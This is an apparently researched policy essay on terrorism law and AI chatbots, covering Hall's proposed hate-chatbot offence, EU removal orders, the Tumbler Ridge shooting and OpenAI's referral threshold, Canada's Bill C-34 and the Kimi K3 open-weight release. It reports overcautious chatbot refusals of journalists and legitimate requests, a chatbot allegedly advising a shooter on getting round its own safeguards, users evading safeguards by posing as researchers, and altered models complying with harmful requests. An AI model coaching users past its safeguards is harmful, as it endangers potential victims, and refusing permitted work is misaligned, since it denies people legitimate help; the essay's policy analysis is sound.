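### An offence for programs made to stir up hatred

Hall's main suggestion was that the government consider a new offence of making or supplying a program specifically designed to stir up hatred on the grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He modelled it on computer crime law, under which a hacking tool can be illegal before anyone uses it, so the police don't have to connect its maker to a later intrusion. Similarly, someone who made a hate chatbot could be guilty before anyone talked to it.

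The offence would concern hatred instead of terrorism because it would be very hard to prove that someone had designed a chatbot to produce the narrow kind of statement that terrorism law forbids. A terrorism conviction also brings special controls on offenders after their release, which Hall would reserve for people who need them. He thought that hatred of Jews, Muslims, black people or gay people covered most terrorist propaganda anyway.

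The offence is a sensible but narrow measure against a kind of chatbot that is still rare. It would not cover every chatbot built to spread terrorist ideas. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) describes the conviction of Jacob Graham, who wanted to help others carry out bombings for an anti-government and ecological cause. A chatbot built to spread Graham's ideas might not stir up racial or religious hatred. The offence would also have little effect on the chatbots that terrorists actually use, because Hall expects propagandists to rely on powerful general models.

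Hall rejected several broader measures:

- He would not make cloud companies or other suppliers of infrastructure criminally liable for failing to consider terrorist use, because they are too remote from the harm.
- He took the same view of developers who release a general-purpose model with weak safeguards, and compared them to manufacturers of knives.
- He opposed widening the propaganda offences merely because AI produces more and slicker propaganda.
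- He advised against making it a crime to prepare to encourage terrorism, which he thought would lead to absurd results.

He also decided against an offence based only on an intention that a program should produce terrorist statements. Such an offence could apply to a satirist, or even to the developer of an ordinary model. Criminal law can treat a result as intended when the defendant knew it was virtually certain, and with millions of users, somebody is virtually certain to produce terrorist material.

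These objections to calling developers terrorists don't count against regulating them, because fining a company for poor safeguards requires no proof that anyone there wanted an attack. Hall lists audits, transparency reports, licensing and reports of suspicious activity as alternatives to criminal liability. He also suggests that online safety duties might apply to sites that make general-purpose models available.

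In *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (December 2025), the Home Office agreed that terrorism law generally covers deliberate terrorist use of AI, but accepted that the law is difficult to apply to developers and data engineers. It said ministers would include Hall's recommendation in their wider plans for AI legislation. By April 2026, Hall was describing this as an agreement to look at whether a new offence should be considered, which commits the government to very little.

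### Whether the evidence has changed

Hall wrote in 2025 that Chail's was the only case he knew of, in Britain or probably anywhere, in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack with its user. He had found chatbots presented as satire that would promote terrorism, but knew of none designed to radicalise people. He called it an open question how much practical help AI gave to attackers.

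Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'* made Hall sound more dismissive than he was. The quoted phrase comes from a passage where he sets out what sceptics will "plausibly" say about new laws. A few pages later, he answers them by pointing out that the internet had changed terrorism long before Parliament passed the Online Safety Act.

Much more evidence exists now, including the plots the ICCT analysed and the Boko Haram interviews. Hall's April 2026 report mostly covers events in 2024, and its brief passage on chatbots does not revise his earlier assessment. But he wrote that "slow law lags behind fast tech", and made the digital side of terrorism the theme of his last annual report.

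The newer cases strengthen the argument for safety duties more than the argument for Hall's proposed offence. They mostly involve ordinary chatbots helping with research, planning or writing, and planning an attack is already a crime. But the law gives the company no reason to notice and act. Rupert Jones, a former judge, has taken over as reviewer, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026), so he will carry out any reassessment of the chatbot question after Hall's last report.

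### Removal within an hour

The European Union's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, was written for public posts. An authority in any member state can order a hosting service to remove terrorist content or block access to it across the EU, and the service has one hour to comply. Services that persistently fail to comply can be fined up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Authorities had sent at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023.

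The short deadline makes sense for a video of an attack, because people copy such videos within minutes and each copy can start another round of sharing. The deadline is harder on small companies, which need someone on call around the clock. Even a big service can have few staff. Hall notes that Telegram had close to 900 million users and about 50 full-time employees in 2024.

To issue a removal order, an official must have seen the material and be able to say where it is. For a public post, the official can copy the link. But usually only the user and perhaps the company can see a chatbot's answer, and the user has read it by the time anyone could object. Deleting it afterwards would not make the user forget it, and would remove evidence from the company's records. The EU's rule in any case covers only material that a service stores for a user and makes available to the public.

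Shared fingerprints, like those in GIFCT's database, also depend on somebody having seen the material first. The simplest kind of fingerprint changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. More tolerant kinds are based on what the image looks like. Meta's PDQ system, for example, turns a picture into a string of 256 ones and zeros, and by default treats two pictures as a match if at most 31 digits differ. A cropped or compressed copy may still match, but a newly made picture of the same scene usually won't.

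Chatbot text is even harder to match against a database, because a model asked the same question ten times may give the same instructions in ten different wordings, none of which is in the database. Hall warns that propagandists can deliberately avoid a match by using AI to translate known material, change its pixels or create something entirely new.

Fingerprints could still help a chatbot company when a user uploads a known terrorist manual and asks for a summary or translation, because the company can check the file before the model reads it. This check is cheap, accurate and worth requiring. It would not have flagged Boko Haram's questions about motorcycles, because it only detects known material.

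To detect new material, a company needs a classifier, a program that estimates from a text's content whether it is dangerous. Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers in a day, of which 100 contain real help with an attack. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will find 95 of the 100, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flagged answer in 100 will be dangerous. That may be tolerable if a flag only makes the model check its answer again or sends the conversation to a second filter, but it would be intolerable if every flag led to a ban or a call to the police.

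### Journalists, researchers and the meaning of terrorist content

Companies that risk a large fine for leaving material up, but no penalty for removing it, will remove too much. In 2017 YouTube's automated systems removed thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria, including some that investigators wanted as evidence of war crimes. A terrorist's film of an atrocity and a human rights group's copy of it may be identical, so they cannot be distinguished by fingerprint matching.

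All three legal systems try to protect legitimate uses. The EU's definition excludes material published for education, journalism, art or research, or to counter terrorism. Australia's definition of crime and violence material is limited to cases "without justification". In Britain, journalism and academic research can be a reasonable excuse for possessing information useful to terrorists. These protections work best when someone can examine the context, such as which newspaper published a video or which university employs a scholar, but a chatbot often has only the user's own account of it.

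Mistakes are also less visible in a chatbot. If a platform removes a journalist's post in response to an EU order, it must normally tell her, and she can complain. If a chatbot refuses to tell her how a terrorist group recruits teenagers, she will probably try another one, and the regulator will never hear about it. Online safety rules for chatbots should therefore make companies measure wrongful refusals and publish the results, rather than rely on complaints to reveal them.

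Even lawyers find it difficult to decide accurately what terrorism law covers. Britain banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation in July 2025, relying partly on the clause in the definition of terrorism that covers serious damage to property, although no court had settled what counts as serious damage. Hall imagines someone holding a placard that opposes the ban without supporting the group. This is arguably an offence, because the law requires only reasonable suspicion that the person is a supporter, but Hall insists that disagreeing with the home secretary must be lawful. An overcautious company will make its chatbot refuse to write such a placard.

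Hall suspects that moderators seldom apply terrorism law, because they would have to infer what the author intended and whether a defence applied. Instead, they remove terrorist material under simpler company rules, such as a ban on violent content. This is probably the best anyone can expect, but it means that what people may say depends more often on a company's terms of use than on laws passed by Parliament.

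British law may also change. The government has asked the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation to examine the offence of encouraging terrorism, and the reviewer's *Terms of Reference* (2026) include how it "can and should operate in the online environment". Because the Online Safety Act defines terrorism content by reference to such offences, widening this one would also widen what companies must remove. Legislators who want to stop chatbots from helping with attacks would do better to name that conduct directly, as Australia's rule on instruction in violence nearly does, than to widen an offence written for speeches and leaflets.

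### The invented case in Australia and Britain

In Australia, the company and eSafety would first dispute whether the chatbot's safeguards were adequate. The company would point out that the safeguards blocked some of the man's requests. eSafety could reply that safeguards are inadequate if a user can get past them by claiming to be a researcher, and that the company was therefore running a high impact generative AI service. If eSafety won, the company would have had to test for this weakness and fix it, and could be fined for not doing so. If eSafety lost, the company would have had few duties beyond enforcing its policy against such use, which it did by banning him.

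The standard also requires the providers it covers to report pro-terror material to the police as soon as practicable if they believe in good faith that it is evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or safety in Australia. Staff who banned the man because he seemed dangerous at some uncertain time in the future could say that they saw no immediate threat. His questions about the place he meant to attack might not have been pro-terror material either. The rule would have clearly applied only if he had asked for instructions and revealed that he was about to use them. Canada's bill concerns whether companies should have to report earlier than that.

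The site where he downloaded the open-weight model would probably count as a model distribution platform. It would have to set and enforce rules for uploaders, but an ordinary model that can also answer dangerous questions would probably stay online. Once he ran his own copy, he was a customer of the cloud company, not of an AI service. The Australian standard leaves companies that only host other services to a different code.

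In Britain, the Online Safety Act as Parliament passed it would apply to the chatbot only if it searched the web or let users share material with one another. The proposed extension would cover the chatbot either way and require the company to reduce the risk that it gives users illegal instructions. General information about a crowded place would still be lawful. The Act requires companies to report child sexual exploitation to the National Crime Agency, but does not similarly require them to report suspected terrorists.

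An older law, the Terrorism Act 2000, might have mattered more. It makes it a crime to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that a person knows or believes could help prevent an act of terrorism. Hall calls this offence unique because it punishes passivity, even in someone who disapproved of the attack. In 2024 courts convicted several people of it, including a woman who had learned through her son of a planned suicide attack.

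An employee in London who read the man's conversations and believed he was planning a political killing, but only closed his account, could have committed this crime. An employee who thought he was fantasising would not have committed it, nor would one who never read the conversations because software had automatically banned the man. The offence therefore gives a cautious company a reason not to look too closely. It would also be hard to enforce against moderators in other countries, who may do much of the reviewing.

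## Canada after Tumbler Ridge: when a company should tell the police

Canada has no general equivalent of the British offence of withholding information about a planned terrorist attack. A chatbot company that bans a dangerous user can usually decide whether to tell the police. That freedom became a national controversy in February 2026, when someone OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT eight months earlier killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

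### What OpenAI knew and did

- June 2025: OpenAI's automated review system flagged a user who was describing scenarios of gun violence, and staff debated whether to alert the police. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, according to Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine. OpenAI banned the account.
- 10 February 2026: The user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students, a teacher's aide and herself at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, The Canadian Press (2026) reported. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, only afterwards.
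- 24 February: Federal ministers met OpenAI's representatives. They threatened to change the law unless the company quickly changed its rules, according to The Logic, a Canadian news site.
- 26 February: OpenAI disclosed that Van Rootselaar had a second account, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).
- April: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as reported by Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

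Canadian authorities do not appear to have classed the attack as terrorism. News reports describe it as a mass shooting, and because Van Rootselaar died, prosecutors never had to decide whether to bring a terrorism charge, which would have required evidence of a political, religious or ideological purpose. The case still shapes terrorism policy because a company that reads such messages has to decide whether to tell the police whatever the user's motive, and a reporting rule written in response would also cover terrorists.

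OpenAI's software had flagged the right account, and some of its staff were worried enough to consider calling the police. They did not call because the company's threshold required the danger to be imminent. That test suits an emergency that needs police at once, but works much less well for a plan that develops over months. In June 2025 the company's leaders could honestly have concluded that no attack was imminent. Even then, police can use a warning to talk to the person and the family, or to find out whether there are guns in the house.

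It is much less certain that a warning would have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the family's home over mental-health concerns, and had once removed guns that they later returned. A report about violent messages might have made them look into the case again, or they might have filed it with the earlier concerns and not acted on it.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. It said that a user no longer has to reveal a target, a method and a time before staff will consider a referral, and that mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company also said it would have referred Van Rootselaar's messages to the police under the new rules, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). That is easy to claim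 in hindsight. A better check would be to give reviewers several hundred old flagged accounts, including Van Rootselaar's, without telling them which one was hers, and count how many they would refer.

In September, attention moved from OpenAI's silence to what ChatGPT had told the shooter. Mother Jones published what it said were parts of the conversations. In them, the chatbot vividly described violence and advised Van Rootselaar on getting round its own safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The magazine did not disclose its sources, and its reporter was still waiting for answers from OpenAI, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). If the account is accurate, a duty to call the police would have addressed only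 part of the problem, because ChatGPT's safeguards also had a weakness that persistent testing might have found.

### The chatbots and content covered by Bill C-34

The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*, in Parliament on 10 June 2026. The bill also regulates chatbots that the public in Canada can reach through a website or app, that hold unscripted, human-like conversations, and that can simulate a lasting relationship such as friendship or therapy. A chatbot must also exceed a user threshold that the cabinet has yet to set, unless the cabinet designates it as a significant risk.

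ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify. The requirement about relationships concerns what a chatbot can do, and most general chatbots, not just companion apps, can play a friend if a user asks. An open-weight model that somebody runs privately would not qualify, because the public cannot access it.

The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content:

- intimate images shared without consent
- material that sexually victimises children or revictimises survivors
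- encouragement of self-harm, suicide or eating disorders among children
- bullying of children
- material that stirs up hatred
- incitement to violence
- terrorist or violent extremist material

The last category includes content that encourages, instructs or trains somebody to commit or facilitate a terrorist act, or that tries to recruit them. It excludes content with a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, education or art.

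The two most relevant categories of content leave a gap between them. Instructions count as terrorist content only if the act they assist has a political, religious or ideological purpose. The incitement category requires no such purpose, but it covers only content that actively encourages or threatens violence. If a chatbot helps someone plan a school shooting that has no such purpose, and never encourages him, its answers may therefore fall into neither category. The shooting that ministers cite in support of the bill may also have lacked such a purpose. Parliament could close the gap by adding instruction in serious violence to the incitement category, much as Australia's standard covers such instruction whatever the motive.

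Operators of these chatbots would have a "duty to act responsibly", with three main parts. They must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content. They must also reduce the risk of certain harmful behaviour, including posing as a human and encouraging acts that could kill or seriously injure someone. Finally, if a user expresses an intention to commit such an act, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human can respond.

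Interrupting the conversation could help someone who is angry, suicidal or undecided, but a committed attacker would probably start a new one and hide his intention better. Nobody outside the company would know that he had revealed it.

A company that breaks these duties could face a penalty of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Osler's summary, *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). Offences such as defying an order from the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, carry fines of up to 5% or C$20 million.

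### Guidelines on notifying the RCMP

The bill's firmest obligation on police referrals falls on the regulator, the Commission, rather than on companies. The Commission must issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP, what information to send and how to send it. The guidelines must cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

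That wording is broader than OpenAI's threshold in 2025, because the harm need not be imminent. It also avoids the need to define terrorism, since the person's motive is irrelevant. But the Commission must consider privacy, equality and freedom of expression when it writes the guidelines, so it could still recommend referral in only some of these cases.

Each operator would also have to give the Commission a digital safety plan that includes the criteria and processes, "if any", it uses to decide whether to notify the police. The plan would have to state how many notifications the operator made, to which police forces and in what circumstances. The operator would have to publish the plan, but without the circumstances or anything else about notifications that could prejudice an investigation.

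Disclosure would have had some value before Tumbler Ridge, because outsiders could have seen that OpenAI required an imminent threat before telling the police, and could have argued about that threshold. But the words "if any" mean that a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. Companies may also leave confidential commercial or technical information out of the public version, and some will probably argue that their thresholds qualify.

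Guidelines are weaker than a reporting duty because ignoring them would not in itself break the law. They could still influence a company's behaviour, because a judge in a negligence case might treat them as evidence of what a reasonable company does, and few executives would want to explain after an attack why they had disregarded official advice.

The bill may also allow a stronger rule without an amendment. It requires chatbot operators to take any measures that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, and those measures could include calling the police. A company would probably object that Parliament had chosen to address police reports through guidelines, so legislators who want a binding duty should write it into the bill.

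The bill has another weakness that would be easy to fix. A social media company that blocks violent or terrorist content throughout Canada must preserve it for a year so that police can obtain it, but the chatbot provisions contain no such requirement. A chatbot company could ban a user, delete his conversations on its normal schedule and have little to give police eight months later.

On 5 December 2026 the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, told the committee he was open to amendments, and the government's majority lets it decide which ones pass. The bill must then pass the House and the Senate. After that, the government would have to set up the Commission,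 which would have to publish draft regulations for comment, as Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains.

Most of the argument has been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hatred, with little attention to police referrals. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations. The omission matters a great deal for police referrals, because the threshold will determine how many people the police hear about.

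### British Columbia's demands

Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, welcomed the bill but complained that it did not require AI companies to report violent content to the police, which her province had requested. Miller told her that the government preferred guidelines, according to Fraser Valley Today. The Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported that Eby, the premier, had called in February for a consistent national threshold for reporting.

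After the Mother Jones article, Sharma said on 25 September that she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). She needed federal help because Canadian provinces can regulate businesses but cannot create criminal law. In April, she had said that the province might regulate chatbots itself if the federal government did not act, according to CFJC Today (2026).

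A company could be punished for what its chatbot told an attacker or for what its staff failed to tell the police. Punishing it for the chatbot's answers would be difficult because nobody at the company intends or foresees a particular answer, a problem Jonathan Hall found in British law. Failure to report is easier to define, because a prosecutor could show what an employee had read and when.

Parliament might not need a new offence for the worst failures to report. Canada's existing offence of criminal negligence covers a failure to act only where the law imposed a duty to act. If companies had a binding duty to report threats to life, one that recklessly ignored an obvious threat could be prosecuted under that offence. Guidelines probably would not have that effect.

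### How many referrals would be right

Any duty to report depends on finding a few dangerous people among a huge number of harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users in a year and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then keep 80% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share who are planning violence |
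|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Referred to the police after review | 720 | about 1,000 | 42% |

As with the classifier for dangerous answers, more than 99% of the detector's flags are false. A law that made companies forward every flag would send police about 111 false reports for each correct one. Human review before reporting would greatly reduce the number of false reports, and it is affordable. Reviewing 100,900 accounts at 15 minutes each would take about 25,000 hours, or the work of roughly 15 full-time employees.

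The result depends heavily on the invented figures. If only 100 users were planning violence, reviewers would refer 72 of them along with the same 1,000 harmless people, and 7% of referrals would be correct. The assumption that reviewers can dismiss 99% of false flags is also generous, since they can read what a user wrote but cannot talk to him. A referral counts as correct in this example if the user was planning violence, even if he would not have carried it out.

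Suppose reviewers lowered the threshold and referred 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. They would refer 810 planners instead of 720, but also 5,000 harmless people instead of 1,000, which is about 44 more mistaken referrals for each additional planner. That might be acceptable if a mistaken referral led to a quiet check by a specialist, but not if it brought armed officers to the door.

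### Duties that already exist elsewhere

Several legal systems already have rules for people who learn through their work of a threat to someone's life. These rules differ in what triggers them and in whether they require the person to act or only allow it.

| Rule | Who it covers | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Hosting services | Awareness of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Must promptly inform the authorities |
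| *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling | Psychotherapists | A patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person | Must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim |
| *Smith v. Jones*, a 1999 Canadian Supreme Court ruling | Professionals with privileged information | A clear, serious and imminent threat to an identifiable person or group | May break confidentiality |
| Guidelines under Bill C-34 | Regulated online services, including chatbots | Circumstances the Commission will define, based on reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | "Should" notify the RCMP |

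Article 18 is the closest model for a binding duty. It requires a company to report a threat once it becomes aware of it, but the same law forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users. The article covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as those already under way, and the threat doesn't have to be imminent.

Whether the EU rule covers chatbots is less clear. A hosting service stores information at a user's request, and a chatbot that saves conversations arguably does so. But the EU's legislators had websites and social networks in mind, and a company could argue that generating an answer is a different service. The EU could settle the question by adding a sentence that names chatbots.

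The therapists' rule comes from a 1969 killing. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim, which may require more than calling the police.

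A therapist has met the patient, knows his history and is trained to judge whether he means what he says. A reviewer at a chatbot company may have a few minutes and no clinical training, but can read the user's exact words, sometimes from several months of conversations, while a therapist relies on memory and notes. The comparison supports a duty on companies only where a trained person has examined the conversation, not where a classifier has only given it a high score.

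There is also some evidence that a duty to warn can backfire. In a 2014 study comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may hide violent thoughts if they know their therapist must report them, or therapists may avoid patients who seem dangerous. One study can't settle the matter, because states that adopt such laws may differ from the rest in other ways. But it is a good reason to measure the effects of a reporting duty for chatbot companies instead of assuming that more reports would prevent deaths.

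Canadian and American privacy laws already let companies disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens life. OpenAI could therefore have called the police if it had judged the danger to be an emergency. A new duty would matter most in less urgent cases, where a company's lawyers may be unsure whether the emergency exception applies.

### Lawsuits and Florida's investigation

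Without waiting for Parliament to act, Tumbler Ridge families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more at the start of September. They argue that the company should have notified the police when it closed the shooter's account, according to The New York Times (2026). The survivors also allege that ChatGPT induced Van Rootselaar to carry out the attack, The Guardian (2026) reported.

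American courts do not normally make a company protect strangers from one of its customers. If American law applies, the plaintiffs' failure-to-warn claim will succeed only if a court recognises a special relationship like the one between therapist and patient. They must also show that a report would probably have prevented the attack, which may be hard because police already knew the household. The inducement claim treats the chatbot more like a defective product and depends more on what ChatGPT wrote than on what the police would have done.

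Lawsuits can force a company to produce internal messages that it would not publish voluntarily, and they can compensate people who were injured, which Bill C-34 would not do. But they are a poor way to set the threshold for reporting a user to the police. A jury sees a killer's account but not the thousands of similar accounts whose owners attacked no one. After a large verdict, a cautious company might report almost everyone its software flagged.

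Florida is investigating OpenAI over an earlier attack, in which a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused had used ChatGPT beforehand. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, opened the investigation in April 2026 and soon made it criminal. It focuses on what the chatbot told the accused, which is a different issue from OpenAI's decision not to report Van Rootselaar. Prosecutors would have to connect the chatbot's answers to a guilty state of mind in the company or one of its employees.

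### The case for a duty, and the case against

Supporters of a duty to report point out that a company may be the only outsider who knows about a plan. A lone attacker may tell no friend, relative or doctor, but spend weeks discussing violence with a chatbot. If the company bans him without telling the police, it protects its own service but not the people he might attack. Without a duty, executives also decide whether to report, and they may worry about publicity, legal risk and losing customers. A common rule would at least make them accountable to someone outside the company.

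Opponents fear that a duty to report users to the police will become a duty to monitor them. Bill C-34 does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, but a company afraid of punishment might search anyway. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, encouraged this fear by saying that officials needed to understand which conversations "law enforcement is currently blind to", according to paNOW. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a civil-liberties group, complains that public debate quickly moved from gun control to OpenAI's failure. Its report, *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns against putting AI under state control.

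A mistaken report can do serious damage. In 2020 a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. Most such visits end peacefully, but the more mistaken referrals a reporting duty produced, the more often a visit could go wrong. The people most likely to be reported by mistake would include novelists, people with intrusive violent thoughts and teenagers who make dark jokes.

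Some people would also stop confiding in chatbots. In a survey for Canada's privacy commissioner, 89% of Canadians were at least somewhat concerned about their privacy, according to The Logic. This doesn't prove that people will change their behaviour, but someone frightened by their own violent thoughts has an obvious reason to hide them from a service that might call the police. They might then lose the only conversation that could have directed them to a crisis line.

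The best-documented danger of a duty to report is that it could overload the police. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and a national clearinghouse received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Researchers at Stanford found that police struggled to pick out the urgent ones, partly because many reports lacked useful information. Threats of violence are harder to judge than illegal images, so a badly drafted duty could produce a worse backlog.

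These objections are strong against a duty to report everything suspicious, but much weaker against one that begins only when a trained employee has read a conversation and has reasonable grounds to suspect that the user intends to kill or seriously injure someone. According to paNOW, Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, wants roughly this kind of law, one that requires companies to tell police about serious threats but is narrow enough to protect privacy.

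Under a workable reporting law, companies would send only the relevant messages to a specialist RCMP unit, which could check them against other information before any local officer visited the user. The law would protect companies that reported in good faith but turned out to be wrong. The unit would tell companies what became of their reports and publish the share that proved justified, so that Parliament could adjust the threshold for reporting.

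A company could avoid such a duty by not reading anything. To prevent that, the law could require a trained employee to review every account that a large service bans for violence, and to record why they did or didn't refer it to the police. This would require no new scanning, because the company has already identified those accounts. OpenAI had already done such a review in Van Rootselaar's case, so a lower threshold for referral would have determined whether it told the police.

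### The invented case in Canada

Suppose Bill C-34 has become law in its present form, the man lives in Canada, and the chatbot is popular enough for the law to cover it. Because he has a political cause, instructions for his attack would be terrorist content, and the company would have had to take adequate measures to avoid providing them. It could be fined if people could regularly get past its safeguards by claiming to be researchers. The exclusion for education would not help the company much, because his purpose was not really educational, but the regulator would have to accept that the chatbot could not detect this.

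The rule on crisis interruptions would probably not have applied, because he presented himself as a researcher and so had no reason to say he meant to kill anyone.

When staff banned him, the guidelines would probably have advised them to notify the RCMP if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that he was planning a deadly attack. Planning a terrorist attack is a crime in Canada, so detectives might have used three weeks of his conversations to obtain a warrant and found the rest of the plan. If the messages were more ambiguous, an officer might only have spoken to him. He might then have given up or become more careful.

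But the company could also have banned him and told nobody, as it did in the original case. The Commission could not have fined the company merely for disregarding the guidelines. The company's next digital safety plan would have described any criteria it had for calling the police and stated how many times it had called them.

A binding duty would have required the company to tell the police about him before he moved to the open-weight model. After that, no chatbot company would have another chance to report him, because he was using a private copy on a rented server, which the bill does not cover, and nobody was reading what he typed there.

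## The release of Kimi K3: terrorism and openly published models

Only the user sees what they type into a private copy of an open-weight model, and no government can recall the copies. Regulators therefore have to act mostly before the developer publishes the weights. The Beijing company Moonshot AI offered its new model, Kimi K3, as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, which gave regulators eleven days.

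### Eleven days in July

Early benchmarks put K3 close to the best American models, although Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that the benchmarks might overstate how reliably it did real work. Demand was so high that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers within three days, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. During this period K3 was in effect a closed model, because Moonshot could see its customers' accounts, adjust the safeguards and ban people, and outsiders could not inspect or alter the model.

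Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the hosted service and reported on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In another test, K3 tried to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks and never gained full control of the target program, the most serious outcome. The best models did so in about half the cases.

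These results were fairly reassuring about K3's ability but not its safeguards, which did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had to use Moonshot's own hosting, which limited the tests they could run. They examined only cyber capabilities, and the version updated on 12 August still does not cover weapons or attack planning.

| Period | What foreign regulators could do | What they could not do |
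|---|---|---|
| Before 16 July, while K3 was private | Ask Moonshot for early access | Make Moonshot agree |
| 16 to 26 July, while K3 was only a service | Test the service, publish a warning, ask for better safeguards or a delay | Examine the weights, or test K3 without Moonshot's filters |
| From 27 July, once the weights were public | Test everything, and put pressure on companies that host or run K3 | Recall copies or see private use |

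If K3 had done alarmingly well, neither institute could have ordered Moonshot to wait. The European Union had set binding duties for developers of new models, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, six days after Moonshot published the weights. Only China's government had direct authority over the company throughout.

Researchers have since been able to run tests that were impossible during those eleven days, though too late to affect the decision to publish. For example, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's filtered service with the published weights running without a filter at another company. Tests like this can separate the safeguards in the model from those that Moonshot adds around it.

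### What changes when the weights are public

Anyone with a model's weights and enough technical skill can remove its safeguards. A private copy has no user account, so no company can check the user's identity or ban him. It sends no logs to the developer, so the developer cannot notice a plan, refer the user to the police or link him to an attack afterwards. If researchers later find that the model gives dangerous help, the developer can correct the next version but not the copies people already have.

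Closed models have weaknesses too. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But xAI and Google can fix a weakness for every user at once.

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark included two models that third parties had altered. One complied with 89% of harmful requests and the other with 100%. Anyone could download both from mainstream model-hosting sites at the time.

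Openness did not reliably predict safety among unaltered models. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Falcon3's good score means that its developer took care with the published version, but it doesn't show that a copy altered by somebody else would be safe.

Some developers release models with very few safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI companies, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on cyberattacks or on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

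### How far behind open models are

A law that covered only closed models would still delay some misuse, because the best open models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found a similar gap using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

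The gap was roughly the same in December, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared in June.

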